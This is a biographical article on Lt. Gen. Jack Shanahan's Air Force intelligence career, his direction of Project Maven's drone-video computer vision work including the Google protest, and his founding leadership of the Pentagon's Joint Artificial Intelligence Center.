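# Jack Shanahan: from Air Force aviator and intelligence commander to founding director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

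## How did a fighter navigator come to run Air Force intelligence?

John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan is a retired lieutenant general who served in the United States Air Force from 1984 to 2020. He was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon team that began putting machine learning into military intelligence work in 2017, and then of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was set up to spread AI across the Department of Defense. These were the department's first two organisations for getting AI into daily use rather than researching it. *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank where he is an adjunct senior fellow, credits him with helping to shape the department's approach to AI well before it became a subject of public debate. He is not Patrick Shanahan, the Deputy Secretary of Defense who ordered the JAIC's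 creation in 2018.

### Nineteen years before intelligence

Shanahan came to AI through intelligence, a field he entered late. He earned a chemistry degree from the University of Michigan in 1984 and was commissioned there through ROTC, which trains officers at civilian universities. He then attended navigator school in California, according to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*. He was never a pilot but became a weapon systems officer, who sits behind the pilot in a two-seat fighter and runs the sensors and weapons. One veteran of that seat in the F-15E told The Flyboy Podcast that the job meant integrating all the aircraft's sensors for both air combat and ground attack. The 55th Wing Association's *55th Wing Commanders*, a roster for a wing Shanahan later led, lists him as "Fighter nav" and his predecessor as "Fighter pilot".

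From 1986 he flew and also taught other weapon systems officers, first in the F-4 at Clark Air Base in the Philippines and then at Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina, where he moved to the newer F-15E in 1991. Two years later he went to the Air Force Weapons School in Nevada, whose graduates return to their squadrons as experts on weapons and tactics. He was the top academic graduate and the outstanding graduate of his F-15E course, and he returned to his squadron as its chief of weapons and tactics. In 1997 he went back to the school as operations officer of its F-15E division, and a year later he got his first command, the school's support division.

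Between flying posts he earned master's degrees from the Naval War College in 1996 and the National War College in 2001. He was a co-winner of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's essay contest while earning the first, and won the National War College commandant's award for writing while earning the second. He also spent a year in South Korea with a combat operations squadron and two years in Hawaii running a branch that planned regional exercises for U.S. Pacific Command.

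Shanahan's listed assignments include no intelligence post for nineteen years, from September 1984 to late 2003. He was not an intelligence officer for roughly the first half of his service, although anyone who knows him only from Maven could easily assume he had been one throughout his career. It is less clear how the change came about. He told Atkinson and Whisman in *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* (2021) that his background was "a dog's breakfast" and that after a while he "got involved in a lot of different things beyond fighter aviation". He described a run of luck that he could not have repeated, rather than a plan.

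### The 480th Intelligence Group

Shanahan took his first intelligence command, the 480th Intelligence Group at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, as a colonel on 1 December 2003. During the invasion of Iraq earlier that year, the group had done the work he would later try to automate.

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military term for collecting information with aircraft, satellites and other sensors and making it usable. After collection, somebody has to turn the raw signal into something a person can look at (processing), work out what it shows (exploitation) and get the answer to whoever needs it (dissemination). These three steps are called PED.

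Siegel's *Warfighters reach back to Langley* describes the group's crews in 2003, under Shanahan's predecessor, Colonel Larry Grundhauser. They worked in trailers inside an old aircraft hangar, nearly 7,000 miles from the fighting, and handled material from U-2 spy planes and from Predator and Global Hawk drones. Analysts watched a live feed or several sources at once during shifts of six to twelve hours. Most were as young as 19 or 20. They followed a priority list of targets from the air headquarters in the theatre, and usually took five to twenty minutes to confirm or rule out activity at an airfield, compound or convoy. When one analyst noticed Iraqi soldiers following the instructions on a leaflet dropped by coalition forces, the headquarters learned in less than ten minutes that the troops were surrendering.

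The squadrons that exploited drone and U-2 imagery left the group on 30 November 2003, the day before Shanahan arrived, and joined other groups in a new 480th Intelligence Wing under Grundhauser, according to the wing's historian (Lent, 2012, *480th Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing Heritage Pamphlet*). The group kept its older work. It was the only producer of targeting imagery for the F-117 stealth aircraft, and it made threat-recognition materials and certified the imagery that crews loaded into their mission-planning systems. It also supplied pictures of display sites to the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's aerobatic team. Shanahan's first job in intelligence was therefore to support aircrews, and he should get neither credit nor blame for how the Air Force watched drone video in the early years of the Iraq war.

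He left in 2005 for a policy post at the Pentagon, as senior military assistant to the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs.

### Two wings and the Joint Staff

In August 2007 Shanahan took over the 505th Command and Control Wing at Hurlburt Field, Florida. Command and control means knowing where forces are, deciding what they should do and getting the orders to them. The U.S. Air Force's *Colonel Koprucu assumes command of 505th CCW* describes the 505th as the service's only wing dedicated to doing this at the operational level, which covers a whole air campaign. The wing had more than 870 people at ten locations, according to Ropelis (2008) in *AFCEA's Emerald coast chapter honors keynote speaker*. Its work was largely training and testing. Shanahan was responsible for improving the air operations centres from which commanders run a campaign, and for exercises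 that mixed real aircraft with simulators and computer-generated forces. He later gave the example of an aircraft flying over Alaska with one real contact and one simulated contact on its radar display, which the crew cannot tell apart.

In April 2008, Shanahan told communications officers at a lunch about problems that sound familiar from his later career. According to Ropelis's report of the talk, global networks held overwhelming amounts of information, and systems did not always communicate with each other. Shanahan treated technology as only part of the answer, saying his wing attended to "people, processes and systems, in that order".

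In April 2009 Shanahan took command of a second, much larger wing, the 55th, at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Hodgman and Hansen reported in *55th Wing welcomes new commander* that it was the largest wing in Air Combat Command, the headquarters over most of the service's fighter and reconnaissance units. Its six groups and 30 squadrons had missions that included worldwide reconnaissance, information warfare, presidential support and arms treaty verification. Shanahan also had to keep the base running for 90 other units, including U.S. Strategic Command. For the first time, he commanded crews who went out and collected intelligence.

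He became a brigadier general that June. In Danielson's *55th Wing Commander gets star treatment*, he is already a master navigator with more than 2,600 flying hours, but he has only the basic intelligence badge. His last official biography lists the master intelligence badge, more than 2,800 hours, and a new aircraft, the RC-135, a large reconnaissance jet that the 55th flew. He probably flew the extra hours during his time at Offutt.

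From March 2011 to April 2013 he was back at the Pentagon as the Joint Staff's Deputy Director for Global Operations (J39). He was responsible to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for overseeing and coordinating operations worldwide. According to the Joint Information Operations Warfare Center's *IO Sphere*, a Defense Department journal, these covered reconnaissance, space and missile defence, information operations, "military information support" (the newer name for psychological operations), and special technical operations. Under the Pentagon's January 2011 definition, information operations combine several capabilities to influence or disrupt an adversary's decisions while protecting one's own.

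Shanahan wrote an essay on the subject for the journal's December 2011 issue, when large budget cuts were coming. He called the cuts an opportunity and argued that commanders should sharply cut duplicate efforts and combine what they already had before asking for more. He was enthusiastic about cyberspace, then the fashionable growth area, but opposed creating a new "stovepipe", a capability that one organisation runs in isolation from the rest. He thought cyber tools were worth having insofar as they helped to influence an adversary, who was still a human being. He became a major general in September 2012.

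### The ISR Agency and Twenty-Fifth Air Force

In June 2013 Shanahan took command of the Air Force ISR Agency in San Antonio, Texas, which had begun in 1948 as the Air Force Security Service and been renamed several times. One of its units was the 480th wing, by then much larger than when he had served under it ten years before. Lent counts more than 5,300 military, civilian and contractor personnel in 2012, and five ground stations in the United States, Europe and the Pacific, linked by the Distributed Common Ground System. The station at Langley had worked on Predator missions since 1999. As head of the agency above the wing, Shanahan was now responsible for the drone video he had missed in 2003. A June 2014 photograph in *480th CoC* (Harvill, 2014) shows him taking the wing's colours from its outgoing commander.

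On 29 September 2014 the Air Force turned the agency into Twenty-Fifth Air Force, a "numbered air force", which is the layer of command between the wings and a major headquarters such as Air Combat Command. Shanahan stayed on as commander. He told Rosenberg in *Shanahan* (2014) that the idea came from the Air Force's Secretary and its Chief of Staff, General Mark Welsh, who were concerned that the service organised its ISR forces differently from all its other forces. The agency had reported to a staff officer at headquarters, but Twenty-Fifth Air Force would answer to Air Combat Command, whose four-star general had a strong say in how the service divided its money.

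The Air Force had tried something similar before. The U.S. Air Force's *Twenty-Fifth Air Force (ACC)*, an official lineage, shows the organisation under Air Combat Command from 2001 to 2007, but Shanahan judged that the people in charge then had too many other priorities. Unlike the earlier version, the new one had aircraft. Amann reports in *Former AF ISR Agency now numbered Air Force* that at the ceremony Shanahan also took over his old 55th Wing and the 9th Reconnaissance Wing in California, which brought U-2s, Global Hawks and RC-135s. A single commander now had both the planes that collected intelligence and the analysts who did the PED, in a force of about 26,000 people. The slogan was "1-800-ISR", one number for anybody who needed intelligence from the air, but Shanahan told Rosenberg two months later that this was still an aspiration.

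Shanahan singled out one intelligence customer, "Blue Four", the fourth and usually most junior crew member in a formation of four fighters. Blue Four, perhaps a lieutenant, may not know what they could learn from national signals intelligence about the threats ahead. Shanahan said intelligence support at that level had been "hit or miss" and that a planned new wing for targeting and analysis would concentrate on it.

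Shanahan had a second chain of command in this job. According to the Potomac Officers Club's *John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*, the head of Twenty-Fifth Air Force also commanded the Air Force's Service Cryptologic Component, which intercepts and analyses foreign signals as part of the national effort. In that role he answered to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who is also chief of the Central Security Service, the body that links the armed forces' codebreakers and eavesdroppers to the NSA. He was the Air Force's sole authority for this signals work, whether it supported a battle or the national leadership. The two chains met in his former group, the 480th Intelligence Group, which the Air Force had closed in 2008 and revived in 2010 at Fort Gordon, Georgia. Its airmen did analysis and reporting alongside the NSA's centre there.

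The claim that Shanahan "ran Air Force intelligence" is nearly right. He commanded the operational forces, while Lieutenant General Robert Otto held the senior intelligence post at headquarters, deputy chief of staff for ISR.

### More video than anyone could watch

Those forces were stretched. Shanahan told Rosenberg that demand for ISR was "insatiable" in every combatant command (a joint headquarters that runs American operations in a given region or field), and that his units had been almost fully committed for 13 or 14 years. The wars in Iraq and Syria now needed the same aircraft as the war in Afghanistan, and every extra flight made more work for the analysts.

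He encountered that second problem again in August 2015, when he became a lieutenant general and joined the staff of the Pentagon's Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence as Director for Defense Intelligence (Warfighter Support). This was a staff job, and he commanded no wings or ground stations. He was responsible for ensuring that the combatant commands had the intelligence policy, processes and resources they needed for their operations, and for resolving their complaints about intelligence across all the services.

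The worst of it was full-motion video, the continuous film that drones send back. Analysts could not know beforehand which parts mattered, and they watched it by eye for up to 12 hours at a stretch, which Shanahan called "mind-numbing". He told Atkinson and Whisman that a drone might spend ten hours of a 12-hour mission flying back and forth or filming clouds, and that at first somebody had to review all of it.

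Hiring more analysts would not fix this. Shanahan told an industry conference in 2017 that "adding 1,000 more intelligence analysts is neither realistic nor feasible" on current budgets, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). That would have been nearly a fifth of the 480th wing as Lent counted it five years earlier. Newer sensors were also making the problem worse. Gorgon Stare, a camera system for drones, filmed so wide an area that analysts could not possibly look at the whole scene, Shanahan said in OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018).

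In the same November 2017 interview, Shanahan said he wanted automation to give analysts back the time to think, test their own conclusions and consider contrary views. He did not present it as a way to cut staff, and doubted that anyone had ever shown that automating analysis reduced the number of people needed. He also wanted to move analysts off what he called an industrial-age production line, in which each team worked through a single stream of data. He had made a similar complaint about stovepipes six years earlier.

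Shanahan gave the video problem to a Marine Corps colonel on his staff. They found nothing in the Department of Defense that they could field within six months to a year, so they turned to commercial companies. The companies said that computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, could solve the problem. In April 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven, and Shanahan became its director while keeping the Warfighter Support post.

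## What did Shanahan do as director of Project Maven?

Robert Work created Project Maven on 26 April 2017 by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the department had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and had to move much faster. The team's first task was to field software that would "augment or automate" the processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED) of drone video in the campaign against ISIS, starting with computer vision that could detect and classify objects and alert an analyst. The team had to get video labelled and algorithms built, find enough computing power, and fit the results into existing military systems in "90-day sprints".

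In the memo, Work gave the directorship to the Director for Defense Intelligence (Warfighter Support), the post Shanahan already held, without naming him. According to Shanahan, Work said this was really a job for the whole department, but nobody else was working fast enough or on a large enough scale, "so you're it".

The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence would oversee the team, but the team would report directly to Work every month. Breaking Defense noted that the first report was due five days after he signed, including a weekend. The team had no budget of its own and needed Congress to approve a transfer of $70 million, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017).

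### Whose idea was it?

Shanahan gave one of two accounts of where Maven came from in a November 2017 interview with the journal Over the Horizon (OTH). He said Maven "already existed" as work on overhead imagery by Will Roper's Strategic Capabilities Office, which adapts existing weapons to new uses, and that his own team joined forces with Roper under that name. Reporting from the time partly supports this. In May 2017, Government Executive described the two offices as working closely together. It also mentioned a Pentagon project, then more than a year old, to find mobile missile launchers, mostly in satellite images. That may have been the work Shanahan meant.

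In *Project Maven*, a 2026 book based on more than 200 interviews, Katrina Manson credits Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine on Shanahan's staff, with the idea of using AI on drone video. Kraus (2026) retells the story in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book. Work liked Cukor's idea and asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, and that was enough to impress Work.

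Work was already looking for something like this. Manson told The Wire China that Work used to drop in on the "Breakfast Club", a group of senior defence and intelligence officials who discussed how to keep America's technological lead. Cukor attended too. Work was worried about China and saw AI as a step towards autonomous weapons and command systems.

Both accounts could be true. Roper's office may have had the name and the satellite work, while Cukor had the idea of starting with drone video. Manson's version is more detailed, but she spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year, so it may partly reflect his view of events. The idea doesn't come from Shanahan in either account, and he later said that he gave Cukor the problem.

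### What Cukor did and what Shanahan did

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Allen (2017) described Maven as "directed by" Shanahan and "led by" Cukor. Manson makes the same distinction in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), calling Shanahan the director and public figure and Cukor the man who drove the daily work. Cukor began with a team of six, none of them an expert in AI or computer science, and stayed until late 2021.

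In the second part of his interview with Over the Horizon (2018), Shanahan said the project was moving faster than anything he had seen in the department because Cukor was "just getting it done". Cukor was an intelligence officer who was also certified in defence purchasing, which was rare. He could tell when officials were bluffing about what the rules forbade. Maven had special authority to buy things quickly but had not yet needed it. Shanahan gave an unnamed Marine colonel the same credit in March 2019 testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021).

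Shanahan was accountable to Work for the project and made the case for it to others. In May 2017 he was in Silicon Valley looking for engineers. In June he told an intelligence conference that the department was playing catch-up "from a position of deep disadvantage", as Trajectory reported. In October he spoke to more than 300 people from industry and universities at an event in Maryland (Pellerin, 2017, *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*). He also had to manage the expectations of General Raymond Thomas, the head of Special Operations Command, who was pressing for AI tools and might find the first ones disappointing. Shanahan said some people in the department wanted Maven to fail because its pace threatened them.

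It is harder to say which of the big decisions were Shanahan's. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, describes Cukor pushing the military to use barely tested systems in live wars. But Shanahan defended that policy in public, and as director he was responsible for it.

### From raw video to a box on the screen

Shanahan explained the method to OTH about three weeks before the first software went into the field. People mark the cars, buildings and human figures in a large number of images, and the computer vision software adjusts until it can mark them in new images. Companies had repeatedly told Shanahan that "data is everything", and he came to agree that the data mattered more than the algorithms.

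The team first had to get hold of the video and clean it up. About 60 percent of the footage showed nothing useful. Manson told The Wire China that the team found several years of old video in cupboards and could not make it work with current systems. The first people to label the images were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled swear words on the images. The team then turned to commercial firms, and by November 2017 Shanahan had a labelling company under contract. Allen reported in December that people had labelled more than 150,000 images and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January.

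Maven gave the same data to four small companies, two of them in Silicon Valley, and each built its own algorithm. Shanahan called this "the Darwinism approach". He expected some of the algorithms to suit drone video and planned to keep the others for different problems. He also said that a big internet company, which he did not name, was working on Gorgon Stare, the wide-area camera. It was very probably Google, whose part in Maven became public the following March.

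After testing, the team installed the algorithms on the computers that received the drone's video, with the later goal of installing them on the drone itself. On the analyst's screen, the software drew a box around each object it recognised and added a confidence level, an estimate of how likely it was to have identified the object correctly. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then worked out the object's coordinates and placed it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. Shanahan told OTH that this last step would "allow for targeting and other operational activities".

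Shanahan did not expect the first version to be good. He planned three sprints, the first with only a few kinds of object and a few kinds of drone, and the later ones with many more. He called this "prototype warfare", which meant delivering something imperfect quickly, letting the users find its faults, and fixing them. He thought an algorithm might be obsolete after six months, so the usual five-year upgrades made no sense. Analysts worked with the software engineers from the start.

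The same thinking led the team to begin with the ScanEagle, a small drone that was not a "program of record" (an established programme with its own funding and formal requirements). The Distributed Common Ground System, which linked the Air Force stations Shanahan used to oversee, was a program of record, and he expected its managers to resist letting a small start-up add an algorithm to a billion-dollar system.

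Shanahan wanted the software to augment analysts, not replace them, so he was careful with the word "automate", although Work had used it in the memo. He feared that decision makers would remove people before the technology was ready. He had been reading Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to the computer Deep Blue, and took from him the idea that a person and a machine working together through a good process will usually beat either one alone.

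He took a similar view of weapons. An analyst identifies something and gives advice, but someone else decides whether to fire. Shanahan expected humans to keep making that decision for the foreseeable future, but he would not say they always would. If the United States began to lose to an enemy that used autonomous weapons, he said, it would have to decide whether to "play by different rules".

### The first deployment

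The first algorithms reached special operations forces in early December 2017, meeting the deadline Shanahan had announced in May. Accounts differ on where. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) places the deployment at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Shanahan had told OTH that the software was going to units in Africa, and Manson names the base as Baladogle, in Somalia. Africa is much more likely, because the Government Executive article itself reports that the team had trained the software on video from the Middle East and then found that the deployment area looked different, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals.

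A few days into the trial, the software identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60 percent of the time. The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 percent. Shanahan called this ability to improve the software in the field perhaps one of the team's most impressive achievements.

Allen was even more enthusiastic. On 21 December he called Maven's success "frankly incredible" and the new capability "game-changing", and he reported strong praise from its users. But Manson told Hendrix that the software examined each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked everything in view. She said the operators found this distracting and soon stopped using it. Kraus, summarising Manson's book, writes that they disconnected it, and that even after it became useful,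 more than half of its detections were wrong.

The figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the sources do not say exactly what they measured. Suppose ten people are in view and the software draws twenty boxes, eight of them around people. It has found 80 percent of the people, but 60 percent of its boxes are wrong. Software that marked everything could easily produce such results. The team also tuned the algorithm to one place for a week, and a good score there did not guarantee a good score elsewhere. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert later fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines. The team had trouble judging any of these scores, partly because nobody had measured how well human analysts did.

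Manson is more convincing about the users' opinion. Allen wrote within three weeks of the deployment, and most of his evidence was about how quickly a small team had bought and delivered the software. His praise for that speed holds up, but Shanahan did not defend the rest for long. He told the Senate in March 2019 that first-sprint algorithms "are not game-changing", and that their purpose was to get operators to say what was wrong with them.

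In November 2017 Shanahan predicted an awkward couple of months in which the software would work "perfectly well" but analysts would keep staring at the screen out of habit. He was partly wrong, because operators in Somalia had good reason to distrust the software.

Maven recovered by sending someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them. Together they settled practical questions, such as whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. An algorithm then won over some of the doubters during a live raid by spotting someone hiding in the bushes whom no human analyst had seen. Kraus reports that use spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and that by then the algorithms were also working on text, photographs and security cameras. But many potential users were still reluctant, and Manson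 describes the technology as "extremely shonky for years after that".

### The Google protest

Cukor had wanted to work with Google from the beginning. According to Manson, he got no reply from DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, and made no progress with the research group Google Brain. Google Cloud was looking for customers and took the work. It was to supply computer vision algorithms and, Cukor hoped, a map display that would be a kind of Google Earth for war.

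The news site Gizmodo revealed the arrangement in March 2018, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). Google replied that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reported. By early April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stating at the start that Google "should not be in the business of war", according to The New York Times.

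In the text reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018), Google employees objected to helping with military surveillance that had "potentially lethal outcomes". They also argued that Google was risking its users' trust, on which it depended. They wanted the company to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. A group of academics supported them in a letter excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Int'l Committee for Robot Arms Control writes letter*. The academics accepted that reports on Maven emphasised the role of human analysts, but thought the technology was "poised to become a basis for automated target recognition".

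Google's managers told staff the project was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives saw the potential for $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). Several employees resigned. On 1 June 2018 Google told its staff that it would finish the 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it, though The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not ruled out other military AI work. Google also published AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped that promise less than seven years later.

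Work, who had left office by then, was angry. He said he was "alarmed" and that the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves", according to Engadget (2018). He argued that Maven could save lives but agreed that it might end "with us taking a shot".

Shanahan's public comments while in uniform were milder. In a March 2019 speech, reported in Route Fifty's *'Grave misperceptions' of DOD's AI work sidetracks key conversations* (2019), he complained that some people imagined the Pentagon had a free-willed artificial general intelligence in a basement, ready to "roam indiscriminately across the battlefield". He wanted more openness to get the discussion back on track. That November he shared a stage with Kent Walker, a senior Google executive. FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'* quotes him as saying that transparency and a willingness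 to talk about what each side wanted might be the biggest lesson he had learned. By staying quiet, Google and the Pentagon had let others define the project.

Shanahan showed no obvious resentment toward Google. He said its team had given Maven "tremendous support" and good products, and he was sorry that some of its engineers had felt ostracised by their colleagues. If the break had to come, he preferred that it come then rather than on the verge of a war. Walker called the withdrawal a decision about one contract, which gave Google time to work out its principles.

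Shanahan also said that Maven was not "a weapons project" and had never been controversial to him or his team. The first claim is true in the sense that the software did not fire anything. But the employees had written about surveillance that could lead to someone's death, not about free-willed machines, and they had understood where the project was heading. Shanahan had mentioned targeting as a use for the technology in both of his 2017 interviews, before the protest began. Manson concludes that Cukor and his backers intended to use AI for targeting from the outset, although for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in internal discussions. Her published interviews and excerpt do not show how far Shanahan shared that aim.

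The Pentagon did not adopt the openness he recommended either. Kraus notes that it has exempted Maven from freedom of information requests since shortly after the protest. After Google's contract ended, a small company called Xnor.ai maintained Google's algorithms for Maven until Apple bought the company in early 2020 and ended the work.

### After Shanahan

While Shanahan was director, Cukor asked Palantir, a data analysis company, to build the map display he had once wanted from Google. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, whose use grew after Shanahan left for the JAIC around the start of 2019. The Army began testing it for targeting in 2020, and from 2022 American forces used it to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart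 System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

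## What did he build at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center?

On 27 June 2018 Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed the memo creating the JAIC and assigned Dana Deasy, the department's Chief Information Officer, to set it up. Maven had brought AI to intelligence analysts, and the JAIC would try to bring it to the rest of the department, from helicopter mechanics to accountants.

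The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had already proposed a central AI institution like the ones that gave the United States its lead in nuclear weapons. The board wanted the new centre to advance applied research, according to *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research organisation RAND. The JAIC got the more practical job of delivering AI that was ready for use to people who needed it, while long-term research stayed with agencies such as DARPA.

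Jack Shanahan arrived about six months after the memo, so he did not choose the JAIC's task or its place in the hierarchy. He also did not choose its first two projects, which were named in a list released on 28 September 2018, according to a timeline in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). The Senate confirmed him as director on 12 December. His official biography dates the job from that month, but on 12 March 2019 he told senators that he had held it for "just over 2 months", which suggests he started in early January. He had already commissioned the RAND study in December.

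He started with a small staff, mostly military officers on loan for six months. The deputy director told the Inspector General's auditors that the constant turnover would make it hard for the JAIC to do its job. The JAIC had 30 people in March 2019 and 75 authorised posts for fiscal 2020.

The JAIC's budget was about $89 million in fiscal 2019. Some accounts put the next year's figure at about $200 million, but Shanahan, explaining the department's $927 million request for its three major AI programmes, told the Senate in writing that the JAIC's share was $268 million. His figure fits that total, which also included $250 million for Maven and $409 million for DARPA.

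### National projects, local projects and a common foundation

Shanahan described his plans for the JAIC in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), a prepared statement to a Senate subcommittee. The JAIC itself would run a few large projects called national mission initiatives, which would tackle problems that several of the armed services shared. Specialists from across the department would join JAIC staff to work on them.

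A component mission initiative was a more local project, run by a service, agency or command within the Pentagon (a "component") with money, tools and advice from the JAIC. Shanahan was discussing uses such as suicide prevention, war planning and career management. He expected to spend about $30 million on six to ten of these projects in fiscal 2020.

Both kinds of project would draw on a common foundation of data, reusable software tools, technical standards and cloud computing. Without it, every team would have to repeat much of what Maven had done, finding and cleaning its own data and working out its own tests and contracts. Each early project was therefore meant to deliver something to its users and to leave data and tools for the next team.

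Shanahan told the senators that he had to give the services an incentive to come to the JAIC. He listed money first and the common foundation second.

### Coordination without control

Jack Shanahan could not give orders to the Defense Department's components, so he needed incentives. In his memo, Patrick Shanahan told components to coordinate with the JAIC on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, and told the JAIC's director to keep an account of the department's AI work. But Jack Shanahan assured the Senate that the JAIC would not control how components ran their projects or spent their money. It would try to get them to use common tools, test their software rigorously and share what they learned.

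Nine months after the memo, components were still not fully coordinating their larger projects with the JAIC. In the hearing record published by the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senator Martin Heinrich asks about this coordination, and Shanahan replies that "it's not fully in place yet". Shanahan said that the department had 511 projects focused mainly on AI in fiscal 2018, and he wanted to know what they were for and what they cost. He stressed that he was not threatening anybody's budget.

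The auditors later found an example of why this limit mattered. The Marine Corps was developing software to identify marines at risk of suicide, while the Army was using data analysis to help prevent suicide among its soldiers. A joint project might have saved money and served all the armed forces. The JAIC could suggest one but could not halt either service's work or redirect the money. Tarraf and colleagues concluded that the JAIC could catalogue the department's AI activities, but that it was unclear how a catalogue would help spread AI.

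Even the catalogue was difficult to compile, because people disagreed about what counted as AI. A technical manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory told the auditors that one missile project was an AI project, but the project's own manager said it was not.

Shanahan told Heinrich that he believed he had the authority he needed to coordinate projects, and that section 238 of the 2018 defence authorisation law would grant it. This was too optimistic. The law gave the department a year to name a senior official to coordinate its AI work, but the department did not name Shanahan until 2 October 2019, seven weeks late. JAIC officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI across the department until then.

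### The first projects

The maintenance project began with the H-60 helicopter, which the Army and its special operations forces flew. The software would learn from past maintenance records and predict which parts were likely to fail, so that mechanics could replace them before they did. Shanahan said in his prepared statement that the project started with the H-60 partly because there was enough data to train the algorithms.

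He was less positive in his later written answers to the senators, where he reported that important entries in the maintenance records were often missing, wrong or not detailed enough, and that the services kept inconsistent records for related systems. The Navy's maintainers blamed some of the gaps on poor communications at sea. The JAIC had to rely on experts to correct the records afterwards. The helicopter project was fairly small, but Shanahan thought that what the team was learning about data would help every later project.

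The most concrete maintenance results at the hearing came from the Defense Innovation Unit, a separate organisation that buys commercial technology for the military. It estimated that its software could cut unscheduled maintenance on six subsystems of the E-3 radar aircraft by 28 percent. The JAIC was supposed to help spread this software to other aircraft and vehicles.

The disaster relief project also built on an algorithm that won a 2018 Defense Innovation Unit competition for identifying objects in overhead images. The algorithm helped emergency workers find flooded areas and impassable roads after Hurricane Florence that September, before Shanahan joined the JAIC. He added tools and lessons from Maven and planned to use the software for wildfires as well as hurricanes. He called the mission "inspiring" and saw it as a chance to work with companies and universities.

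The auditors' account of the JAIC's progress up to March 2020 describes the purpose of the maintenance and disaster projects but gives no results for either. This is only weak evidence that the projects failed, because the audit covered governance and security rather than how well the software worked. But without reported results, Shanahan's plans in the hearing should not be taken as a record of what the JAIC delivered.

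The cyber defence project was due to start in fiscal 2020, with help from U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. The software would map the department's networks, detect suspicious events and identify accounts that intruders had taken over. It is unclear how much of this reached users before Shanahan left.

Shanahan also announced a larger project for fiscal 2020 that would focus on operations against "peer" competitors, meaning countries such as China and Russia. In March 2019 his team was still working out what problem the project should solve. In May 2020 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton won a contract worth up to $800 million over five years to support this warfighting work. Shanahan left soon afterwards, so his successors are mostly responsible for its results.

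In the spring of 2020, JAIC staff responded to the COVID-19 pandemic by building a prototype called Project Salus to help U.S. Northern Command and the National Guard predict shortages of essential supplies. It is hard to tell how much either came to rely on it.

Some of the easiest gains were probably in office work. Shanahan told the senators that the JAIC had not been concentrating on this when he looked at it a couple of months earlier, but that he now wanted a small office to help others automate routine tasks, beginning with finance. Tarraf and colleagues agreed that AI for running the organisation was the "low-hanging fruit". They expected AI for combat operations to take much longer to spread, because the algorithms were fragile and designed for commercial uses.

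### Ethics and testing

In July 2018, before Shanahan's appointment, the department's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board to draft principles for the ethical use of AI. The JAIC's part was to advise the board and then help put the principles into practice. The board made its recommendations in October 2019, and the department adopted the principles on 24 February 2020. A photograph published by FedScoop shows Deasy and Shanahan speaking to the press about them that day.

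The principles require people to exercise "appropriate" judgment when they develop and use AI. They also call for steps to avoid unintended bias and for safety and security testing throughout a system's life. They do not ban any type of weapon.

In August 2019 Shanahan told reporters that he planned to hire an ethicist, and the JAIC later brought in Alka Patel to lead its ethics policy. At the Senate earlier that year, Senator Mazie Hirono had asked him who in the department was responsible for the ethical use of AI. He replied that many people would share the responsibility, including developers, trainers, leaders and users. His answer reasonably described how people should behave but did not settle who would be accountable for a serious mistake. The auditors raised a similar problem in 2020, saying the department would need a way to determine who was legally responsible if an AI-controlled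 vehicle misidentified an object and killed someone. They wanted the JAIC to issue standards for such cases.

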